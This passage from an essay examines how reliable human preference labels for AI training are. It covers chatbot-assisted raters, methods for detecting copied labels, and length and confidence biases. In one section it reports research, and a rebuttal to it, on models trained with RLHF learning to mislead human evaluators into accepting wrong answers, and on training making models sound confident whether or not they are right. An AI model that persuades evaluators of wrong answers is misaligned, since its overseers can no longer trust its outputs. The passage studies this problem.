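Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood does not distinguish between people who use a chatbot for help, agents that complete a survey when somebody gives them the link, and agents that operate on a recruitment platform without human involvement. They say he showed only that an agent can complete a survey from a link. To stay on a platform, they argue, an agent would also need a believable account history and would have to avoid the patterns that platforms look for across many surveys. They add that nobody can check Westwood's main claims because he has withheld his code. The journal that published Westwood's article rejected their reply, and two of its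 authors have worked for or advised Prolific.

Their main objection is sound, since an agent that can pass a survey's checks need not be common on any platform. Westwood is also right to complain that Prolific hasn't let outside researchers use its detection tool. Outsiders therefore have to take much of what both sides say on trust.

The distinction between agents that need a human and agents that don't is less reassuring to a company that employs raters. Mara has a real account and history, so if she starts an agent to do her ratings and goes to bed, she will still pass identity checks.

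### What is known about preference labels

There is almost no evidence on how often raters let chatbots choose between two answers. The figures for summaries may overstate the rate, because writing a summary takes much more effort than clicking on an answer. But a comparison that involves six hundred words and a written explanation also takes effort, and Veselovsky and Ribeiro expect workers to use chatbots for multiple-choice tasks too.

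Copying a chatbot's verdict is also harder to catch, because a rater who only clicks leaves no pasted text for a company to examine. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs only the labels. The company asks a chatbot to label the same pairs, then looks for agreement between raters that the chatbot's labels can't explain.

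Suppose that careful raters choose answer A on 60% of the pairs for which the chatbot prefers A, and that two careful raters agree with each other on 70% of these pairs. If we instead compare one rater's choice on one of these pairs with the other's choice on a different one, they will agree only 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). The 18-point gap suggests that both raters are responding to something in the pairs that the chatbot's label doesn't capture. Someone who copies the chatbot always chooses A on these pairs, so she agrees with a careful rater 60% of the time whether we compare their choices on the same pair or on different ones, which makes the gap zero.

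Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the method on preference labels for 10,461 pairs of AI answers. They couldn't tell which of the original raters had cheated, so they replaced some with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4, clicked at random, or usually gave the most common answer. A randomly chosen original rater scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater about 85% of the time. With Dawid and Skene's method, the figure was 68%, and it fell as more of the raters copied GPT-4.

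An honest rater can also score zero on this test. If Mara sincerely agrees with the chatbot about every pair, her labels will be identical to those of someone who copies it. A careful rater whose values nobody else shares will also score close to zero, because she agrees with her colleagues no more often on the same pair than on different ones. Removing low scorers could therefore discard sincere opinions. The method works best when each rater either judges independently or copies the chatbot. The researchers warn that detecting raters who blend their own views with the chatbot's may require checking many answers against the truth, which a company can't do for contested moral questions.

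### One model's opinion counted many times

Suppose people split evenly between two answers, but 30% of raters paste the verdict of a model that always picks A. The company will see

$$0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.65$$

so A appears to win with 65% of the vote. This is a shared error, so more labels from the same pool would only make the company surer of it, although the raters who judged for themselves have no preference at all. At the optimisation strength used earlier ($\beta = 10$), a system that began with no leaning would give A about 99.8% of the time.

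If the company knew how many raters were pasting, it could subtract their votes, as it can for random clickers. But if it used the 9% figure from the keystroke research, it would calculate that 62% of independent raters prefer A. Attention checks can't provide a better estimate because AI agents now pass nearly all the conventional quality checks, according to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*.

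Screening raters by how often they agree with each other makes the problem worse, for the same reason that it fails to catch people who always click "safe". On pairs like this one, a rater who relies on a chatbot agrees with 65% of the pool, while one who judges for herself agrees with only 50%. A company that dismissed the raters who agreed least with their colleagues would mostly dismiss people who were doing their own work.

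If raters used different chatbots, their errors would overlap less, but perhaps only a little less. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, compared how GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and groups of human annotators labelled the same quotations. On a scale where 1 means identical labels, the two models scored 0.62 with each other, and each scored less than 0.5 with the humans.

### Following suggestions after reading everything

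Chatbots can shift labels even when nobody cheats. Schroeder and colleagues ran an experiment with 410 annotators, most of whom labelled excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York. Annotators could choose from twenty labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Some worked unaided, and others saw a model's suggested labels. Five people judged each excerpt, and the majority decided how it was labelled.

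The majority chose about 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested for an excerpt when annotators worked without help, and 81 to 87% when they could see the suggestions. This changed what the community seemed to care about. The label for people who based their vaccine decisions on data applied to 4 of the 200 excerpts when annotators worked alone and to 19 when they saw suggestions.

Most of the checks described so far would have missed this. Annotators who saw suggestions took at least as long as the others and failed simple tests of understanding no more often. They also felt more confident, so a company that kept only confident judgments, as Rawls's early conditions recommend, might have favoured the labels the model had influenced.

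We can't conclude that the suggestions made the labels worse. Someone choosing among twenty labels will overlook some that apply, and a good suggestion may remind her of one. The experiment could have distinguished reminders from deference by including some suggestions that clearly didn't fit. Annotators who accepted those too would have been deferring to the model.

### Labels checked against labels made with model help

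The best case for letting raters use chatbots comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a set of reward models built for the developer Skywork AI. The researchers created reference labels for preference pairs, relabelled the pairs by several methods, and counted how often the new labels matched the reference labels. They call a pair objective if its label is uncontroversial and subjective if people might dispute it.

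| How the new labels were made | Match on objective pairs | Match on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without models | 81% | 76% |
| Models and people | 87% | 77% |
| Models and people, with similar labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

Raters with model help seem to do better than unaided raters, but the annotators who made the reference labels had also used models. They could consult search engines and leading chatbots, though the rules forbade them to rely completely on a chatbot. For many objective pairs, a model had judged whether each answer was correct before the annotator looked at it. If an annotator accepted a model's mistake, a rater who accepts the same mistake will match the reference label, and an unaided rater who gets it right will not.

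In the two bottom rows, language models may have made the final choice rather than helped people make it, since Liu and colleagues call the method human-guided curation by language models. The examples in the last row also came from the reference set, so the models could pick up the habits of the people who made it. Without those examples, adding models to people raised the match on subjective pairs by only one point.

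A separate test gives better support for letting annotators use models. The team had the same annotators work under three sets of rules and trained a reward model on the results of each. The reward models' average score on outside benchmarks started at 71.0. It rose 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, and 3.2 points when they followed the full procedure, which included search engines and chatbots. Some benchmarks have checkable answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding, so the gain probably reflects some real improvement in accuracy. The gain is only weak evidence about moral questions, because the score is an average and about three quarters of Skywork's pairs are objective.

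Besides advice on facts, Skywork's annotators received, for each pair of answers, a list of the qualities a good answer should have and a guideline for choosing between the two, both written by a model. Annotators checked and edited these for the reference set and made the final decision, so Liu and colleagues call the result human annotation. But if the model lists firmness and thoroughness as qualities of a good reply to Mara's thirty-first user, the list strongly favours the three-hundred-word answer before any human reads it.

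### Accuracy and authorship

Whether a chatbot's help improves a rating depends on what the company wants from its raters. If it wants accurate labels, a rater who uses a chatbot to find the mistake in a long proof does better work than one who guesses. If it wants the rater's own judgment, a verdict pasted from a chatbot is useless even when it is correct.

Secretly pasting a chatbot's answers is a fault on either view. Under the assumptions used earlier, when three independent raters who are each right 80% of the time agree, they are right 98.5% of the time. If all three paste from one model that is right 80% of the time, they always agree but are still right only 80% of the time. A company that doesn't know about the chatbot will put far too much trust in their agreement. It will also have paid human prices for labels it could have bought from the model for much less.

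The damage is greater if raters consult the model the company is testing. Schroeder and colleagues scored the same GPT-4 labels against two sets of human labels. The score was 0.47 against labels from unaided annotators and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

None of these objections relies on a moral standard, but they apply only when the rater hides the chatbot's help. If she reports it, the company can treat her label as partly the chatbot's. The company must then decide whether that makes the label worse, and someone who cares only about accuracy will say that depends on how good the chatbot is.

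Checking whether a label is the rater's own doesn't require a moral standard either. An election official can reject a ballot that somebody else filled in without having an opinion of the candidates. But the official rejects it because of a political principle, that voters are entitled to choose for themselves. A company that requires raters to make their own judgments needs a comparable reason.

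The company might say that people understand moral questions better than chatbots do. That is a claim about accuracy, so if models became better judges, the company would have to stop insisting that raters make their own judgments. It also couldn't test the claim without deciding which moral judgments are correct.

It might say instead that people should help decide how AI systems behave, because they will have to live with them. This is a moral claim about who should decide, so people who disagree about whether to report Mara's friend can both accept it. That makes it much more neutral than a verdict on the case. It still isn't completely neutral, because someone who thinks an AI system should follow the best moral judgment available, whatever its source, won't consider a good label faulty just because a chatbot produced it.

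The claim also gives Mara no more right than anyone else to decide how a system with millions of users behaves. Her label matters because she stands in for other people. Authorship is therefore most important to a company that has recruited raters to represent the public, and much less important to one that hires chemists to spot mistakes in chemistry.

### When advice leaves a judgment one's own

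A judgment can still be a rater's own when she has taken advice. Rawls wanted judges to inquire into the facts and look for reasons on both sides, and asking a well-informed friend is a good way to do both. Suppose a chatbot tells Mara she missed the sentence saying that her friend's manager had agreed to the arrangement. If she rereads the answer, finds the sentence and changes her mind, the new judgment is as much hers as if her sister had pointed it out.

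It is different if the chatbot says only that it prefers the longer answer and Mara switches because she assumes it knows best. Deferring like this may be sensible on a chemistry question. On a moral question, her label then records that she trusts the chatbot, and the company learns nothing about what she would say after thinking about it. Deferring to her sister would have the same effect on Mara's label but not on the whole dataset, because a thousand raters could all consult the same chatbot but would not all consult her sister.

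A company could measure how much its raters defer to a chatbot by giving them contested pairs of answers along with a chatbot's advice, and deciding at random which answer the advice supports. If 70% choose A when the advice favours A, and 40% choose A when it favours B, the advice has shifted the result by 30 percentage points. Half the raters would see advice with reasons, and the other half would see only a verdict. If the verdict alone shifted choices just as much, the reasons probably had little effect.

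A month later, the company could ask the same people about similar pairs without any advice. If most of the 30-point gap remained, many of them would seem to have made the view their own. If it had nearly vanished, most of them had just gone along with the chatbot. The company could run this test without knowing which answers were right. But the test can't distinguish people persuaded by a good argument from people persuaded by a bad one, and it would count both groups' judgments as their own.

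Veselovsky and Ribeiro warn against treating all chatbot use as cheating, and point out that nobody calls a text synthetic because its writer used a spellchecker. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* asks when help from AI should count as part of ordinary human behaviour, and concludes that researchers must specify whose thinking they want to study. A company whose customers make decisions with chatbots might have good reason to study people together with the chatbots they normally use. It would then need raters who use their own chatbots in their usual way, since a thousand people consulting one model at work don't represent those customers.

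Even raters who work unaided may be influenced by their earlier use of chatbots. Rilla and colleagues cite research in which briefly using a language model reduced the variety of people's ideas when they later worked without one. A company that wanted judgments free of this influence would have to recruit people who had never used a chatbot, and they are unlikely to be typical of its system's users.

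## Whether preferring long or confident answers is a fault

In her thirty-first pair, Mara read both answers in full, used no chatbot, and still chose the three-hundred-word answer over the eighty-word one. An attention check, a time limit or a test for pasted verdicts would not flag her label. Any fault in her label would be in the preference itself.

A company could have three grounds for calling a rater's preference for a long or confident answer a fault. The answer she chose might contain a claim that anyone can check and find false. She might disown her choice if she learned that length or tone had caused it. Or length and tone might be irrelevant to what the company asked her to judge.

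### When the confident answer is wrong

Falsehood is the easiest ground to defend for calling a preference a fault, because people who disagree about ethics can still agree that an answer gives the wrong boiling point. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides such errors. They had five language models answer how-to questions, summarise news articles and write product descriptions. They used hidden instructions to make some answers sound cautious and uncertain and others authoritative and persuasive. Raters on Prolific marked the errors they found, and the researchers themselves carefully checked a sample of 300 answers.

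| Hidden instruction | Raters found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The figures leave out the model's refusals. Raters found the fewest errors where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages match 6 answers out of 48, 12 out of 59 and 14 out of 57, so the rise in real errors could be due to chance. But raters marked three times as many errors in the cautious answers as in the authoritative ones, so tone probably affected what they noticed even if all the answers were equally accurate.

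Inattention doesn't explain this well. In a companion experiment, the researchers planted answers to the wrong question, and raters scored them lower more than 97% of the time. Haste may explain more of it. Raters were supposed to look facts up, but the pay figures imply that they typically had under three minutes to check a pair of answers for seven kinds of error. Someone with so little time has to judge partly by how an answer sounds.

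Other raters scored the answers for overall quality, and their scores correlated strongly with assertiveness (0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation). This doesn't show that they were fooled, because some cautious answers deserved lower scores. The instruction to be cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and one cautious answer to a question about sloe gin disclaimed any knowledge of it and explained ordinary gin instead.

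In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training a model on such judgments. They gave 35 people three minutes each to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage, and gave ten students ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. Each group judged answers from a model before and after reinforcement learning. The training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the reading task, from 46.7% to 70.2% in another, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming.

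The evaluators tried as hard as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, which would take about fifteen minutes to read carefully.

Both studies used models that are long out of date, and the later one has a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the reading task, the reward model never received the passage, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right. The model being trained received so little of each passage that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults and switched to a newer model in one of the three settings, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

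Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests on people, so the original finding that people given three minutes accepted more wrong answers when the arguments were more persuasive is unaffected. The claim that ordinary training produces such arguments is now much weaker, though they still think the risk is plausible.

Newer research supports the narrower claim about people. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that participants relied too much on confidently worded answers in every language it tested. But *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty increased people's trust, satisfaction and accuracy.

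Length might also hide errors. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) studied human labels on summaries in *Averaging Bias*, under the strict rule that a summary is faithful only if the source supports every sentence. They had five language models judge each sentence separately. The human labels matched the average of these judgments more closely than they matched the strict rule, and a manual review found real errors in many summaries that people had called faithful. If raters treat chatbot answers the same way, one false sentence will lower the rating of a two-sentence answer more than that of a ten-sentence answer.

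A company can ask raters to mark errors sentence by sentence before they choose an answer. The marks show whether a rater who prefers an answer containing a false claim missed the error, which is a factual mistake, or saw it and decided that the answer's other merits matter more. The company can't call that decision a mistake based on the facts alone.

### What a length effect measures

To use either of the other grounds, a company must first find out whether length or tone caused the choice. The usual method adds a term for length to the Bradley-Terry model:

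$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1-P(A \succ B)} = (q_A - q_B) + \gamma(\ell_A - \ell_B)$$

The left side is the log-odds of preferring A, which is zero when raters split evenly. On the right, $q$ is an answer's quality, $\ell$ is its length in hundreds of words, and $\gamma$ is the effect of each extra hundred words.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.3. Mara's longer answer has 220 more words, so its length adds 0.66 to the log-odds, enough to win 66% of the votes if the two answers are equally good. If it wins 60%, the log-odds are 0.41, and subtracting 0.66 leaves −0.25. After this adjustment, the short answer wins by 56% to 44%.

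Public leaderboards, which rank models by visitors' votes, use this method. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), Arena.ai's leaderboard has adjusted for style by default since May 2025, counting an answer's length, headers, list items and bold text. Because each model gets a single number for quality, the estimate of $\gamma$ depends on how votes between the same two models change when the gap in length changes.

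But a model may write more on some questions because it has more to say. Suppose each extra hundred words adds $\kappa$ to the log-odds through information that raters rightly value, and $b$ because raters simply like bulk. Then

$$\gamma = \kappa + b$$

and the votes reveal only the sum. A $\gamma$ of 0.3 could be all information or all bias. It could even combine 0.5 for information with −0.2 for bias, if tired raters give long answers less credit than they deserve. Collecting more votes estimates the sum more precisely without separating its parts, and subtracting $\gamma$ removes the credit for information along with the bias.

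Researchers interpret the adjustment differently. *Copilot Arena* (2025), which compares coding assistants, takes $\gamma$ to measure the influence of style on users' preferences. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which studies votes on a French leaderboard, warns against treating what remains after the adjustment as pure skill. The warning seems right. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove length effects from reward models, but leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length. Thorough explanations tend to be long, and users sometimes ask for them.

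Using a single $\gamma$ also means assuming that every extra hundred words has the same effect. In *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, human raters tended to favour the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large, though neither tendency was strong. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length until repetition became a problem. We would expect both patterns from raters who want enough information and no more.

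### Making the weaker answer longer

An experimenter can control length instead of adjusting for it afterwards. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers compare legal documents that a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, had been instructed to write in "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" versions. The better version was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so we can't tell from the lawyers' choices whether they were responding to quality or length.

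Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of their pairs again. The researchers kept the excellent document in each pair and had the model rewrite the weaker one so that it was now longer than the excellent one, by about as much as it had been shorter. For example, if the excellent document had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version had about 2,000. The excellent documents' share of the choices fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

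Let $q$ be the excellent document's advantage in quality and $g$ the advantage of being longer, both in log-odds. If the rewriting changed nothing except length, then

$$q + g = 0.86, \qquad q - g = -0.25$$

which gives $q = 0.30$ and $g = 0.56$. Length mattered almost twice as much as quality to these experienced lawyers. Yang and colleagues, who do a similar calculation in percentages, attribute about two thirds of the excellent documents' original advantage to length, with a plausible range of roughly 44% to 94%. They also found that in the original comparisons a bigger gap in length didn't give the excellent document a bigger advantage. The lawyers may have responded to which document was longer more than to how much longer it was.

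The result still doesn't isolate a bias. The model wrote a new document each time, and as Yang and colleagues say, the longer one may have contained useful analysis that the shorter one lacked.

A cleaner experiment would pad an answer without adding content and show the padded version to randomly chosen raters. But it is hard to decide whether padding adds content. Repeating a sentence word for word clearly adds no information, but explaining it again in simpler words may help someone who missed the point. A lawyer might consider a sentence of sympathy for the friend's sick mother padding, even if the user thinks it is the best part of the answer.

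The experimenters could test part of this by giving one group the short version and another the padded version, then asking both the same questions about the advice. If the second group did no better, the padding probably didn't inform them. But it may have comforted them, and whether comfort counts as content depends on what the advice is for.

Confidence is harder than length to vary on its own. A researcher can make an answer longer by repeating "You should report her" without changing the advice. But "You must report her" and "You should probably report her" are different claims, so a rater who prefers one of them may be responding to its meaning rather than its tone.

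### Whether the rater would stand by her choice

Suppose Mara sees twenty padded answers beside their originals and picks the padded one sixteen times. Someone choosing at random would do that less than 1% of the time. The company shows her the result and asks whether she stands by her choices. If she says she hadn't noticed the repetition and wants to change them, her labels were mistakes by her own standard, and the company can correct them without having an opinion about length.

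Telling raters that they have a habit also implies that they should give it up, so some may disown their choices to be agreeable. The company could test this by showing other raters a true pattern that few would want to disown, such as how often they chose the more accurate answer. If these raters disowned their choices nearly as often, the first group's answers would be weak evidence that they really rejected their own choices.

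Some evidence suggests that people judge differently when they see what they may have overlooked. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked people to judge AI answers, half of which were wrong. One kind of explanation led them to accept many wrong answers, and they did this least often when the explanation gave an answer's weaknesses as well as its strengths. But the study measured whether people judged correctly and didn't ask them to review earlier choices after learning what had influenced them.

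Mara may also defend her choices by saying that a user can skip what he doesn't need, or that hearing a point twice helps him remember it. The company would then need another reason to call her preference a fault.

### Whether length is relevant to the task

That reason could come from the task. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, raters mostly apply a criterion they have been given. A vegetable-show judge who gives first prize to the largest marrow is right if the class is for weight and wrong if it is for flavour, whatever size he prefers himself. Similarly, if the company asked which answer is more helpful, Mara misapplies the criterion when she rewards length that doesn't help, whether or not she likes long answers.

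This is a good argument when a company has given its raters a criterion, but not all raters get one. Hosking and colleagues told the raters who scored overall quality to use whatever criteria they thought important, and to imagine how happy they would be with each answer. Visitors to Arena.ai vote on answers to their own questions, and a visitor who likes headings hasn't misapplied a criterion. Adjusting her vote therefore helps estimate how the models would compare if style made no difference, but it doesn't correct an error.

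Even a written criterion may not settle whether length is relevant. A student may want a thorough explanation of a theorem, which someone reading on a phone would find too long. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is often clear how to weigh correctness against wordiness in a narrow task such as mathematics homework, and a company could write guidelines for many such tasks.

A feature that doesn't matter in itself, such as a confident tone, can still be evidence of one that does, such as accuracy. People reasonably trust a confident doctor more than a hesitant one if confident doctors are more often right. In the 2023 experiment, though, the authoritative answers seem to have been no more accurate than the cautious ones. Training can also make tone a less reliable sign of accuracy, because if raters reward confidence, the company will train its system to sound confident whether or not the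 system is right. Hosking and colleagues saw preliminary signs of this in Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF and sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality scores.

### A confident and a hedged answer to one dilemma

The user in Mara's thirty-first pair could be given two answers of the same length. Both explain that claiming false hours costs the employer money, that the friend could lose her job, and that her manager may already know. One ends, "You must report her," and the other ends, "I lean towards reporting her, but this is a hard case, and you could reasonably talk to her first."

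Mara prefers the confident answer and stands by her choice. Neither answer contains a factual error. The company can call her preference a fault only if confidence doesn't make this advice better, and that depends partly on how certain anyone can reasonably be about the case.

A weather forecaster's record can show whether her confidence is justified, but there is no agreed record of correct moral verdicts. Someone who thinks the duty to be honest is clear in this case will think the hedged answer fails to tell the user the truth, while someone who thinks careful people can disagree will think "must" is too strong. People who deny that moral claims are true or false may think there is nothing for the confidence to match, and judge each answer only by how it would affect the user.

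Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a standard that avoids some of this dispute. When a choice is hard, they say, a good assistant helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is better. By this standard, the confident answer oversteps an assistant's role even if reporting the friend is right. But the company must still decide whether the choice is hard, which is a moral judgment. If the user had asked whether to help poison the mother, an answer that called the question difficult would be much worse than a flat no. A company that lowered every confident answer's score by the same amount would also train its system to hedge about poisoning.

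The company can at least measure how much tone affects its raters. It can show some raters a confident answer in favour of reporting and a hedged answer against it, and show others the same two verdicts with the tones swapped. Suppose 70% choose reporting in the first version and 40% in the second. The log-odds are 0.85 and −0.41, so the verdict contributes 0.22 (their average) and the tone 0.63 (half their difference). Most raters choose whichever verdict is stated confidently, and the company can establish this without knowing whether the user should report her friend.

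Rawls would probably distrust these raters, because someone who supports whichever side sounds surer hasn't corrected for her own leanings. Asking raters how certain they feel wouldn't solve this, since Wen and colleagues found that people more often accepted a wrong answer with complete confidence after the model was trained on the reading task. The company could find out who is swayed by showing each rater both versions some weeks apart. Rawls would have more reason to trust those who gave the same verdict both times. He might also reconsider the others if they explained that they had weighed both sides and thought this user needed a firm answer, because they would have been judging the advice instead of the friend's conduct.

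Ghafouri and colleagues would ask what preference the labels express. A rater whose verdict changes with the wording seems to have no settled view about reporting the friend, but she may have a stable preference for firm advice. Testing her on other dilemmas would help show whether she does. If she chose the firm answer every time, the researchers could accept that as a real preference, and the company would have to decide whether it had meant to ask about firmness.

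Philosophers who doubt that careful procedure makes a judge reliable would, like Berker, want the further premise that tone ought not to matter. That premise is easy to accept if the raters were choosing the correct verdict, because a confident tone can't make it right both to report the friend and to stay silent. It is disputable if they were choosing the more helpful answer, since a firm answer might help an anxious user whichever side it takes. No experiment on tone would convince these philosophers that the raters who ignored it are good moral judges. They would need an argument about whether to report the friend, or about how much certainty a case like hers allows.

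Researchers who worry that screening removes values would ask which raters prefer firm advice. Habits of speech differ between languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* found that 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of certainty in Japanese weakened a claim, while 80% of those in Mandarin strengthened it. People's reliance on such expressions also varied between languages. Someone from a religious community may expect a definite ruling from anyone she asks for moral guidance, and find a hedged reply evasive. Researchers worried about screening would have little reason to object to an adjustment if raters from every background were equally swayed by tone and later disowned their choices. But if the preference came mostly from one community, whose members still wanted firm answers after seeing the results, the adjustment would remove something they value.
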